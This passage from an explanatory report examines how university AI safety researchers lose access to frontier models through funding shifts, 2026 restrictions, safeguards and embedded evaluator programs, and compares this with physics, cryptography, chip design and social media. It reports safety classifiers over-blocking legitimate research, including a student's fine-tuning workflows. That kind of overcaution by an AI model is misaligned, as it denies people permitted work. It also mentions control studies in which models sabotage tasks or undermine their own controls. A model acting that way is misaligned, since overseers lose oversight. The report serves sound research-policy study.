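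The formula estimates the effect of a small change, so it doesn't prove what the model would have done if Anthropic had left a text out altogether. Outsiders can try the method on OLMo, but they would need Anthropic's help to check the results for its models.

### What companies give researchers who stay

Researchers who receive grants stay at their universities and are usually free to publish. In December 2023 OpenAI announced a $10 million program for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. A company's priorities can change during the several years a doctorate takes. OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, whose work the program was meant to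 complement, five months after announcing the program.

A company fellowship doesn't necessarily come with access to the company's models. Anthropic's Fellows Program, announced in late 2024, offered $2,100 a week for six months, money for computing, and mentoring by the company's researchers. The fellows were to work mainly with open-weight models and public APIs, and to aim for a public paper. They gained advice on which problems mattered and a good chance to impress a future employer, but they mostly had the same tools as a university group with a decent budget.

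OpenAI planned to offer its models as research tools to 100,000 people through ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, starting with 10,000. The program is part of a $250 million commitment to outside science, according to *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* (Campbell, 2026). *OpenAI to provide free ChatGPT access to researchers* (Goel) reports that the commitment also includes the $50 million NextGenAI program for research institutions.

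By August 10, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications covering up to 65,000 people, far more than the first round could meet, and it chose the first 10,000 by lottery. On November 16, in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, OpenAI raised its target to 200,000 researchers and announced 50,000 new grants, first come, first served. Each grant provides ChatGPT Plus for the recipient and up to two collaborators, down from four in the July offer.

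The November grants last 12 months. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year* (2026), applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers in science, mathematics or engineering, with a qualifying paper from the past three years. A doctoral student would presumably have to join as someone's collaborator. About 20,000 researchers from 33 countries had joined since July. In a survey of 251 of them, respondents estimated that the same work would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI, a time saving of about 47%. These estimates are self-reported, and the survey was run by OpenAI, which makes the product.

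### Public and philanthropic money

Some of the larger funds for academic safety research come from governments and philanthropists, though companies contribute to them too. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million and cloud computing credits from Amazon. Applicants didn't have to be in Britain. Anthropic was an early backer. In February 2026 OpenAI added £5.6 million, bringing the fund to £27 million, and the institute announced grants to 60 projects.

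In 2025, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, asked for proposals in technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. That was about seven times its 2016 grant to launch Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Academics, nonprofits and individuals could apply for funding for anything from API credits to a new organization.

In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives US-based researchers and teachers computing time, data and models from federal agencies and companies. OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for work on safety, evaluations and the social effects of AI. The Center for AI Safety gives safety researchers free use of a cluster of 80 Nvidia A100 processors. Each A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cluster has no more than 6,400 gigabytes.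 That is plenty to run a trillion-parameter model, but much less than fully training one would take. Many groups also have to share the cluster.

This money can't buy a closed model's weights, so it is most useful for theory and for research on open-weight models. It also pays salaries, though lower ones than a company can offer. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. OpenAI committed about the same amount to all the outside science it funds through 2027.

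### How many researchers have moved

The best data on researchers' careers come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked publication records to US Census Bureau files on employers and employees and followed 42,000 AI researchers for two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, according to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. Most of this rise came before GPT-2, and all of it before OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, so closed weights can't have started the move to industry, though they may have given later researchers another reason to leave academia.

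Pay is an obvious cause. In 2001 the top 1% of researchers earned $595,000 in industry and $301,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. By the end of the study they earned $1.94 million and $392,000, widening the gap from $294,000 to about $1.55 million. The institute also points to the rising cost of data and computing, and moves out of academia sped up after 2017, the year Google published the Transformer. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who had helped develop assistance games, wanted the data, computing and budget that frontier safety research requires when she joined Google DeepMind, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

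New PhDs have also moved toward industry. The usual figures come from the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks North American computer science departments where their graduates went. Stanford's AI Index republishes them. In 2011, 40.9% of new AI PhDs went to industry and 41.6% to academia. In 2022, 70.7% went to industry and 20% to academia. Because the total number of graduates grew, these percentages exaggerate the fall in the number who stayed in academia. They also cover all of AI, and no comparable series exists for safety researchers.

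Evidence for 2026 is less systematic. De Agostini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, reports that The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, which is probably an underestimate. Some are philosophers, physicists and economists. The Chinese journalist 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, cites The Information's list of professors who left this year. It includes Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who both work on the trustworthiness of AI systems and joined Meta in July. Academic safety research consists of a few dozen groups at most, so two such departures in a month are a noticeable loss.

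### Relevance against independence

Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes an ideal cycle in which professors go to a company, learn what the frontier looks like and return to teach it. But he expects most of his colleagues now on leave to stay in industry. The census data are consistent with this, at least for people who change jobs. 爱范儿 reports that about 70% of those who moved were still at companies five years later. Researchers under 40, who would otherwise supervise students for another 25 years, were about six times as likely to leave as older ones.

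Akcigit and colleagues also found that researchers who left academia permanently published 65% fewer papers a year and filed 530% more patents. The drop in publishing may be smaller in safety research, because The Atlantic found that what companies still publish tends to be about safety rather than the capabilities of their best models. Researchers who move may also produce more important work. Grosse could not have traced the answers of a 52-billion-parameter model at Toronto, and one study of that kind may be worth several on small models.

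The effect on teaching is harder to offset. De Agostini mentions courses canceled because nobody was left to teach them. *From Campus to Community Part Two*, a Linux Foundation report, describes an economic study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin that suggests such losses have lasting effects. They counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for existing companies and 62 to found start-ups. Students at the universities these professors left later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them, most likely because they had learned less about AI. Start-up activity is a poor measure of safety research, but the same students would have been the field's next doctoral candidates. Part-time posts like Barak's avoid some of this damage, provided the professor keeps teaching.

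Professors who stay can lose some independence too. Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on black-box audits and now teaches at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had "some potential idea in their mind" of working for Anthropic. He thinks this narrows what they study and recommend. This is one person's impression, and it is hard to test because nobody records the papers that researchers decide not to write. Casper announced in May 2026 that he would never work for a big technology company, partly because a friend on Capitol Hill had claimed that lawmakers prefer experts with industry ties.

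Other academics have turned down jobs at the companies, while acknowledging that they gave something up. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and the economist Bharat Chandar (2026) note that company staff use models months before the public can. They worry that the people who understand the technology best will all work for the firms that governments need to regulate.

Even Casper would accept company money through a third party, because federal funding for science has become uncertain. The Alignment Project works roughly this way: OpenAI and Anthropic contribute to a fund that a government institute runs. This makes researchers less dependent on a single sponsor than a direct grant would, though a company that dislikes the results can still decline to fund the next round.

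## 2026: the strongest models are restricted or withheld

Until 2026, anyone with a paid account could usually send prompts to a company's best model soon after its launch. In spring 2026, companies began to restrict some of their strongest models to selected customers, which left most academics without even black-box access to them. Grants and free accounts didn't help, because the developers wouldn't sell these researchers access.

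### From selected partners to government approval

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and that the company considered too powerful for general release. Anthropic shared it through Project Glasswing, an alliance of companies that do security testing. Some people suspected that the warnings were marketing. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested a newer version in May on two simulated hacking exercises. The model completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. A university group with an ordinary account couldn't have checked these results.

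The US government became involved in June. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order allowing the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, if their developers agreed. Anthropic then launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but took both offline within days to comply with a directive barring foreign nationals from using them. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved.

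OpenAI called this a temporary step and said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. It widened access fairly quickly, and its July offer to academics included GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. But a rule based on nationality is especially awkward for universities. Many doctoral students in American computer science departments are foreign nationals, so a professor might be allowed to use a model that half the lab could not.

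By mid-July, the administration was deciding which organizations could use new models from both companies, two unnamed sources told CNBC. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these decisions covered the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar program. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

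### How safeguards block research

The public versions of these models came with stricter safeguards. A common one is a classifier that blocks any request or reply whose danger score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attackers but also blocks more harmless users. If 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest, it blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, or more than 50 for every dangerous one it catches.

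Safety researchers are likely to have more requests blocked than the average customer because their requests look like an attacker's. In AI control research, for example, a team may ask one model to sabotage a task convincingly to test whether another model detects it. Long automated experiments are especially likely to be interrupted. If a classifier independently blocks 1% of calls, a run of 200 calls has about an 87% chance of at least one interruption. The missing results can also bias a study, because the classifier is most likely to remove the replies that the researchers wanted to examine.

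In late June, the forum post *Model access for third-parties* predicted that safeguards would contribute little to outsiders' disadvantage, since its author hadn't seen outside safety researchers complain about refusals. Several commenters replied with such complaints. One wrote that cyber safeguards had recently been "a huge issue" for their control work, including on the older Opus 4.8, and that Fable refused a broader range of their work. Someone at Forethought, an AI strategy research organization, reported frequent blocks in about five days of using Fable, mostly while reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. A METR employee thought that METR's ability to measure how well AI does AI research would be badly hurt if it were always subject to Fable's safeguards. These are forum comments, some based on only a few days' use, and none gives a refusal rate.

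*Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения* (2026) describes a similar complaint made in the fall by Shao, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He had been using an open-weight model to generate training examples, and Claude to submit the jobs and analyze the results. Shao said Anthropic's system mistook this for preparation to train a competing model. The system moved him from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, ended his sessions, and blocked workflows that involved fine-tuning.

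Anthropic had not commented, and Shao is the story's only source, although the headline claims that the company was blocking users en masse. If he is right, restrictions on a closed model can also hinder research on open-weight ones.

### Applying for fewer safeguards

Companies can offer a less restricted model to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. One commenter on the forum post named two such programs, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and said outside organizations could apply to both, so a university's computer security group could presumably apply. But the commenter knew of no program that relaxed the safeguards on AI research, which is what many safety groups would need. Another commenter said even Apollo Research had no access to Fable without its strict AI-research classifiers.

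One commenter recalled that access was more informal around 2023, when OpenAI gave many outsiders access to the GPT-4 base model, sometimes after only a Slack message. Another commenter thought that access to any unreleased model might now require government approval.

Universities can also have trouble finding out what access they might ask for. Commenters disagreed about whether METR should disclose any special access it had to models already on sale. Some thought it was reasonable not to, because other groups would then ask for the same access and make the arrangement more trouble for the company. Those groups would include university groups. Other commenters objected that safety organizations shouldn't make the companies' arguments for them.

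### Britain's testers lose access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 with relaxed safeguards and only for approved partners. For the first time, it didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute access before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that similar American organizations did get access. Anthropic gave no public reason at the time. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

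Three weeks later, the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". In October the White House reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The article also attributes the Mythos 5.1 decision to Washington's request.

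The institute lost access for about a month even though it had experienced staff, secure facilities, agreements with the developers, and a minister to argue for it. Universities have much less standing, so a British or Canadian safety group could do little if a company or the US government refused it a model. An American group could still have trouble getting its foreign students approved.

### The model access gap

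The forum post's main worry was about using models rather than studying them. If a company's researchers work with a better model than outsiders can get, they may do safety research faster, and *Model access for third-parties* calls this difference the model access gap. Its author expected the best public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. Let U(t) be how much the best model at time t speeds up research. With a delay of δ, insiders have an advantage of

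U(t) / U(t − δ)

If U doubles every six months, a three-month delay always puts outsiders behind by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same delay puts them behind by a factor of 2³ = 8. So for a fixed delay, that factor grows only if U grows faster than an ordinary exponential. The post illustrates this with projections based on a model from AI Futures, a forecasting group. The last column here is the second divided by the third.

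| Date | Speedup for insiders | Speedup three months behind | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | about 2× | 1.4× |
| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 9× |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 20× |

These are speculative forecasts for software research, and the author thought they probably overstated the gap because AI helps less with much of what outsiders do. The gap also shrinks when AI can't speed up part of a project. If half the work in an academic project is meetings, peer review and experiments with people, and AI can speed up only the other half, then an 84× speedup of that half makes the whole project 1.98 times as fast, while a 9× speedup makes it 1.8 times as fast. The insiders' advantage falls from 9× to 1.1×. It would be much larger for work that a model could do almost entirely by itself.

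It also assumes that companies will keep their best models to themselves. One commenter objected that companies need to release better models to keep their revenue growing. The author replied that there was perhaps a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy. The launches in September suggest it was not the last. Another commenter supported the argument for a different reason, saying that most good safety researchers will probably work outside the leading company when the research matters most, and that even that company may limit its best model to a small part of its staff.

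The best evidence on whether progress is speeding up comes from METR, which interviewed Anthropic employees and analyzed internal data the company supplied between mid-August and late October. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a three-month delay puts outsiders as far behind as a six-month delay would have a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training computation as the cause and guessed that much of the increase came from using AI to do the research.

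*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports METR's caveats that the speedup may not extend to messier tasks that a program can't grade and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). These findings support the premise that progress is accelerating, but benchmark scores don't show how much faster anyone is doing safety research.

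University researchers could not have done this study with public models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, argued that the acceleration was visible only when the data included Anthropic's unreleased models. They also cannot fully check the study, because Anthropic redacted much of the report. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster.

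On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause will widen the gap between insiders and outsiders if employees keep using those models in the meantime. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, which could narrow the gap by slowing insiders too. Current models remain available, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees toward work such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

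### Outside evaluators inside the companies

While the companies restricted their products, they promised a few outsiders much deeper access. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

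Anthropic began with METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face and other organizations.

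OpenAI's program, which has four assessors, started in November. ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

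The outside organizations have less access than OpenAI's employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

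Neither company has named a university among its evaluators. Anthropic is developing three levels of access. The lowest, a narrow investigation with a fixed scope, would be the easiest for a university group to take on, but evaluators at that level need Anthropic's approval to publish, a condition many universities would refuse. The second level would suit a university much better, because evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. Anthropic also wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially, which could exclude groups whose professors work there part-time or whose students rely on its grants.

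## How other sciences fared when universities lost the leading instruments

Before AI safety researchers faced this problem, university researchers in particle physics, cryptography, chip design and social media studies had also found that others held the best equipment, data or knowledge. The results differed greatly between fields.

| Field | What universities lacked | Who held it | Who granted access | Who could publish | What followed |
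|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | The most powerful accelerators | Publicly funded laboratories | The laboratory, advised by outside physicists | The experimenters | University groups kept doing leading experiments, in ever larger teams |
| Cryptography | The best methods, which they had never had | Intelligence agencies | Nobody | Anyone, after a dispute over export law | Outsiders built a field of their own |
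| Chip design | Factories that could make current chips | Chip companies | A publicly funded broker | Designers, about their own chips | Design research grew, but leading manufacturing stayed in industry |
| Social media | Data on what users saw and did | The platforms | The platforms, and more recently European regulators | Outside researchers, about what they were allowed to study | A few major studies, then less free data |

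How well a science fared depended a good deal on whether the instrument's holder had a stake in what outsiders might find, and on whether outsiders had a right of access or got in only at the holder's discretion. Researchers with a right of access apply under published rules, and the holder can't turn them down because it dislikes their question. Otherwise, the holder chooses whom to admit and can end access whenever it likes.

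### Particle physics

Universities built many of the early particle accelerators, but by the 1960s the most powerful ones cost far more than a university could afford. In the United States, those were at a few government-funded laboratories. According to the CERN Courier, regional boards ran the programs at Berkeley and Brookhaven mainly for physicists from nearby universities. Argonne, near Chicago, opened its accelerator to researchers from other institutions in 1964 and ran nearly 300 experiments on it over 15 years.

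Physicists whose universities had no accelerator wanted more than invitations to use one elsewhere. Wilson and Kolb recall in *Building Fermilab* that in 1963 Leon Lederman of Columbia University called for a laboratory that would be open to all users "by right" and give them a strong voice in what it built. Universities formed the Universities Research Association, a consortium intended to give experiments equal consideration on their scientific merit. Robert Wilson became the first director of the resulting laboratory, Fermilab, in 1967.

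A committee of nine physicists advised Wilson on which experiments to accept. To balance the regions, he chose one specialist in electronic counters, one in bubble chambers (tanks of liquid in which particles leave visible tracks) and one theorist from each coast and from the Midwest. A separate users' organization, with about 170 people at its first meeting in 1968, reported to the universities' consortium and not to the laboratory. Wilson also wanted to avoid the in-house groups that had dominated other laboratories, and at first planned for Fermilab's own physicists to make up about a quarter of those doing experiments.

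This gave outsiders a right to fair consideration, but did not guarantee that they would get what they asked for. Users wanted a 25-foot bubble chamber, but the government refused to pay the $15 million, so they got a 15-foot one for about $7 million. Many wanted to start experiments as soon as the accelerator reached its planned energy, partly because their students were waiting, but Wilson kept pushing for higher energies. He also saved money on buildings. One roof leaked constantly, and groundwater ran through the pits where some groups worked. Users complained loudly. Wilson openly admits these failures, and he credits work in those pits with the discovery of the bottom quark.

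Twelve countries founded CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its founding convention requires it to make its results public and rules out military work. Groups from universities around the world propose experiments there and build and pay for parts of the detectors. The two biggest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have about 3,000 authors each, all of whom normally sign every paper. Their joint 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had 5,154 authors.

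Shared authorship credits the people who build and run the detector, without whom there would be no data, but it makes individual contributions hard to see. A doctoral student may be an author on hundreds of papers but have done substantial work on only two or three. Hiring committees have to rely on theses, internal notes and letters from colleagues. University physicists kept access to the leading instrument but gave up much of their freedom to choose experiments, run them quickly and take individual credit.

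Politics can also end this kind of access. CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine, which shut out about 500 researchers at Russian institutes. But the member states made that decision openly, and it had nothing to do with what the researchers might discover.

### Cryptography

University cryptographers in the early 1970s had no access to the leading work because it was secret. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) broke foreign codes and designed the government's own. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, complained that "a nearly total government monopoly" had discouraged others from entering the field. They added that professionals were better at breaking codes, but that amateurs had invented most new kinds of code.

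Their own paper supported this claim. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a key in advance, for instance by courier. Diffie and Hellman showed how they could agree on one over a line that anyone might be tapping. Suppose both know the numbers 23 and 5. The first person secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The second secretly picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵ and sends 19. The first then raises 19 to the power of 6, and the second raises 8 to the power of 15. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper sees only the 8 and the 19. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret powers on an ordinary computer.

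Academics discovered public-key cryptography without the NSA's machines, supported by an ordinary grant from the National Science Foundation, which funds research at universities. Three mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had found essentially the same ideas a few years earlier, but the agency kept this secret until 1997. The academics therefore had to rediscover the ideas, and theirs was the version that banks, software companies and the public could use.

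#### The dispute over the DES key

The two sides first clashed over the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method for protecting unclassified government data. IBM designed it, and the National Bureau of Standards proposed it in March 1975 after consulting the NSA. Banks soon adopted it too. Its keys were 56 bits long, so an attacker could try all 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, possible keys.

A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 20 hours to try every 56-bit key, seven months for 64 bits, and under five minutes for 48. The question was how soon someone could afford such a machine. Most of the estimates below come from Diffie's *Foreword to Cracking DES* (1998). The two from the 1976 workshop come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978).

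| Estimate | Cost of the machine | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie's first, 1975 | $650 million | A week |
| Most participants at a government workshop, 1976 | $10–12 million | 6 months to 10 years |
| One scientist at the workshop, for 1990 | $72 million | A day |
| Diffie and Hellman, 1977 | $20 million | A day |
| Michael Wiener, 1993 | Under $1 million | About 3 hours |

In 1998, 21 years after the government approved DES, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, settled the matter by building a machine that could break it. EFF's *Cracking DES* reports that the machine cost under $250,000 and won a public code-breaking contest in less than three days. The critics were right that DES was weak, but they expected the danger too early, at least from anyone without a government's budget. The Senate committee reported that most of the scientists it consulted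 thought DES would be adequate for five to ten years, which seems to have been a fair judgment.

Outsiders also suspected that the NSA had tampered with the design. The Senate committee concluded in 1978 that it had not, but that it had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, draws on a later declassified NSA history which shows that the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and compromised on 56. This doesn't flatly contradict the committee's account, but it makes the agency's motive much clearer.

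The critics' suspicions about another part of the design were wrong. IBM would not explain how it had chosen the tables central to DES, because the NSA had asked it not to. Around 1990, two Israeli academics published a powerful new way to attack such codes and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM then confirmed that its designers had known of the attack in 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. Outsiders could study every step of the algorithm, but without knowing the reasons for its design, they took some 15 years to learn that the tables they had suspected protected it.

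#### Attempts to restrict publication

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, warning that publishing or presenting work on cryptography could violate arms export laws. Reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. Stanford's lawyer thought Hellman could legally keep publishing, and said the university would defend him if the government prosecuted, though Hellman would have to serve any jail sentence himself. The lawyer advised against letting Hellman's two students present their own papers at a conference that October, since a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. Hellman spoke in their place while they stood beside him on the stage.

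The government did nothing about Meyer's letter, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative and found no harassment of researchers, but it said that vague rules created uncertainty that was bad for creative work. Even a threat without official backing can make a student hesitate, as safety researchers found when AI companies enforced their terms of service unpredictably.

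The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried to obtain a law restricting cryptographic research, but failed to persuade Congress. He settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent papers to the agency before publication. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, it lasted about a decade and collapsed as uses for cryptography multiplied. By then the ideas had spread widely. When three MIT researchers offered to mail out a report on RSA, the first practical public-key code, they received 7,000 requests. According to an internal NSA history, an outside panel noted as early as 1979 that public cryptographers were producing technology once available only to specialists.

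Funding gave the NSA a subtler form of control, because it reviewed relevant grant applications to the National Science Foundation. The Senate committee concluded that the agency had expressed concern about some grants but had not pressed the foundation to refuse them. The declassified history suggests this was partly luck, since the NSA would have tried to stop the grant behind RSA if its reviewers had understood where the work might lead. Export rules also remained a burden for years. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes officials applying them even to open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might attend.

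The academics eventually gained a role in designing the government's encryption standard, as well as the freedom to publish. When the government needed a successor to DES in 1997, it held an open competition, published the reasoning behind the candidates and invited everyone to attack them. Two Belgian cryptographers, one of them at the University of Leuven, designed the winner, which is now the Advanced Encryption Standard.

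### Chip design

A chip factory projects patterns onto a silicon wafer through a set of stencils called masks. Making the masks and setting up a production run cost far too much for a university that needs only a few copies of an experimental chip. If the fixed cost is F and each design adds a cost of v, then n groups that share a run each pay

F / n + v

Suppose F is $100,000 and v is $500. A group on its own would pay $100,500, while each of 50 groups would pay $2,500.

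To share a wafer, the groups first needed a common way to describe their designs. Carver Mead at Caltech and Lynn Conway at the Xerox research center in Palo Alto wrote simple rules that expressed every dimension as a multiple of one length, λ. If a wire had to be at least 2λ wide, for example, the minimum was 5 microns (thousandths of a millimeter) in a factory where λ was 2.5 microns. The same drawing would work in a newer factory with a smaller λ. Students could learn to design a working chip without knowing the details of how a company made it. Good Science Project's *MOSIS* reports that in spring 1980 alone, 250 designers from 15 universities and research organizations submitted 171 projects, which Hewlett-Packard manufactured.

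DARPA, the US defense research agency, then paid the University of Southern California to turn this into a permanent service, MOSIS, which opened in January 1981. According to DARPA's *MOSIS semiconductor service*, researchers sent in their designs electronically, the staff combined them on shared wafers and paid commercial factories to make the chips, and the chips came back in four to ten weeks. *MOSIS in the 1980s* (2025) cites a 1991 DARPA report that counted 12,201 projects over the decade. That count includes projects from customers other than universities, and it doesn't measure the quality of the designs. But students at Stanford and Berkeley used such shared runs for early versions of the simplified processors that companies later sold as MIPS and SPARC.

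MOSIS also outlasted its original purpose. According to MOSIS 2.0, the service's current site, DARPA and the National Science Foundation began a joint program for university design courses in 1985, and DARPA asked for a commercial service in 1987. Paying customers made MOSIS less dependent on a single government program.

The service let universities continue to research chip design and teach students to design chips. It did much less for research on how to make them. A student who received a faulty chip could test it, but couldn't inspect the factory's equipment or change the manufacturing process. Some manufacturing research moved to shared centers such as imec, which opened beside the University of Leuven in 1984 and gets much of its money from industry. Universities still do basic work on new materials and devices, but no university runs a factory that can make a current leading processor.

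Chip designers also fell behind the most advanced manufacturing processes. By the end of the 1980s, MOSIS offered features of 1.2 microns, close to the 1 micron that Intel used for its 486 processor in 1989. All About Circuits reports a new deal that gives MOSIS users access to processes from GlobalFoundries, a large manufacturer that stopped pursuing the most advanced ones in 2018. These processes are good enough for testing many chip design ideas, but testing how a design behaves at the smallest sizes requires an arrangement with one of very few companies and a much larger budget.

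The chip companies had little reason to obstruct this, because they were selling spare capacity and a student's failed processor didn't reflect badly on the factory.

### Social media data

Platforms such as Facebook and Twitter have much more reason to worry about what researchers find. A study might show that their products spread lies or make people hate their political opponents, and lawmakers might act on it. Only the companies have full records of what each user saw, and they decide who else can see those records.

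#### Social Science One and Twitter

In 2018 Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One to avoid this conflict of interest. Facebook would supply data, independent academics would choose the projects, and foundations would pay for them. Facebook would have no right to approve the papers. The founders expected data within months, but privacy concerns delayed the main release until February 2020, and some funders threatened to withdraw.

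That dataset described about 38 million web links shared on Facebook. Facebook added random noise to the counts so that no one could identify individuals. Noise that typically shifts a count by 2,000 hardly matters for a link with a million views, but it makes the count for a link with 1,500 views useless. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the numbers didn't match a report Facebook had published. The dataset had left out about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings the company couldn't determine. Researchers had been working with the faulty data for more than a year, and only Facebook could correct it.

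Twitter had been easier to study because most posts were public. From 2021 it gave approved academics free access to its full archive, up to 10 million posts a month. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced that it would end free access. The large-scale plans it then offered reportedly started at $42,000 a month. Many projects stopped, and researchers could not appeal because the company had never been obliged to give them the data.

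#### The Meta election studies

The most ambitious collaboration began before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, then called Facebook, let a team of outside academics work with its researchers to design experiments on consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. Four papers appeared in July 2023, three in *Science* and one in *Nature*. According to Just Security's *The Meta Studies*, three of the four found that changes such as a different feed algorithm did not significantly reduce political polarization over about three months.

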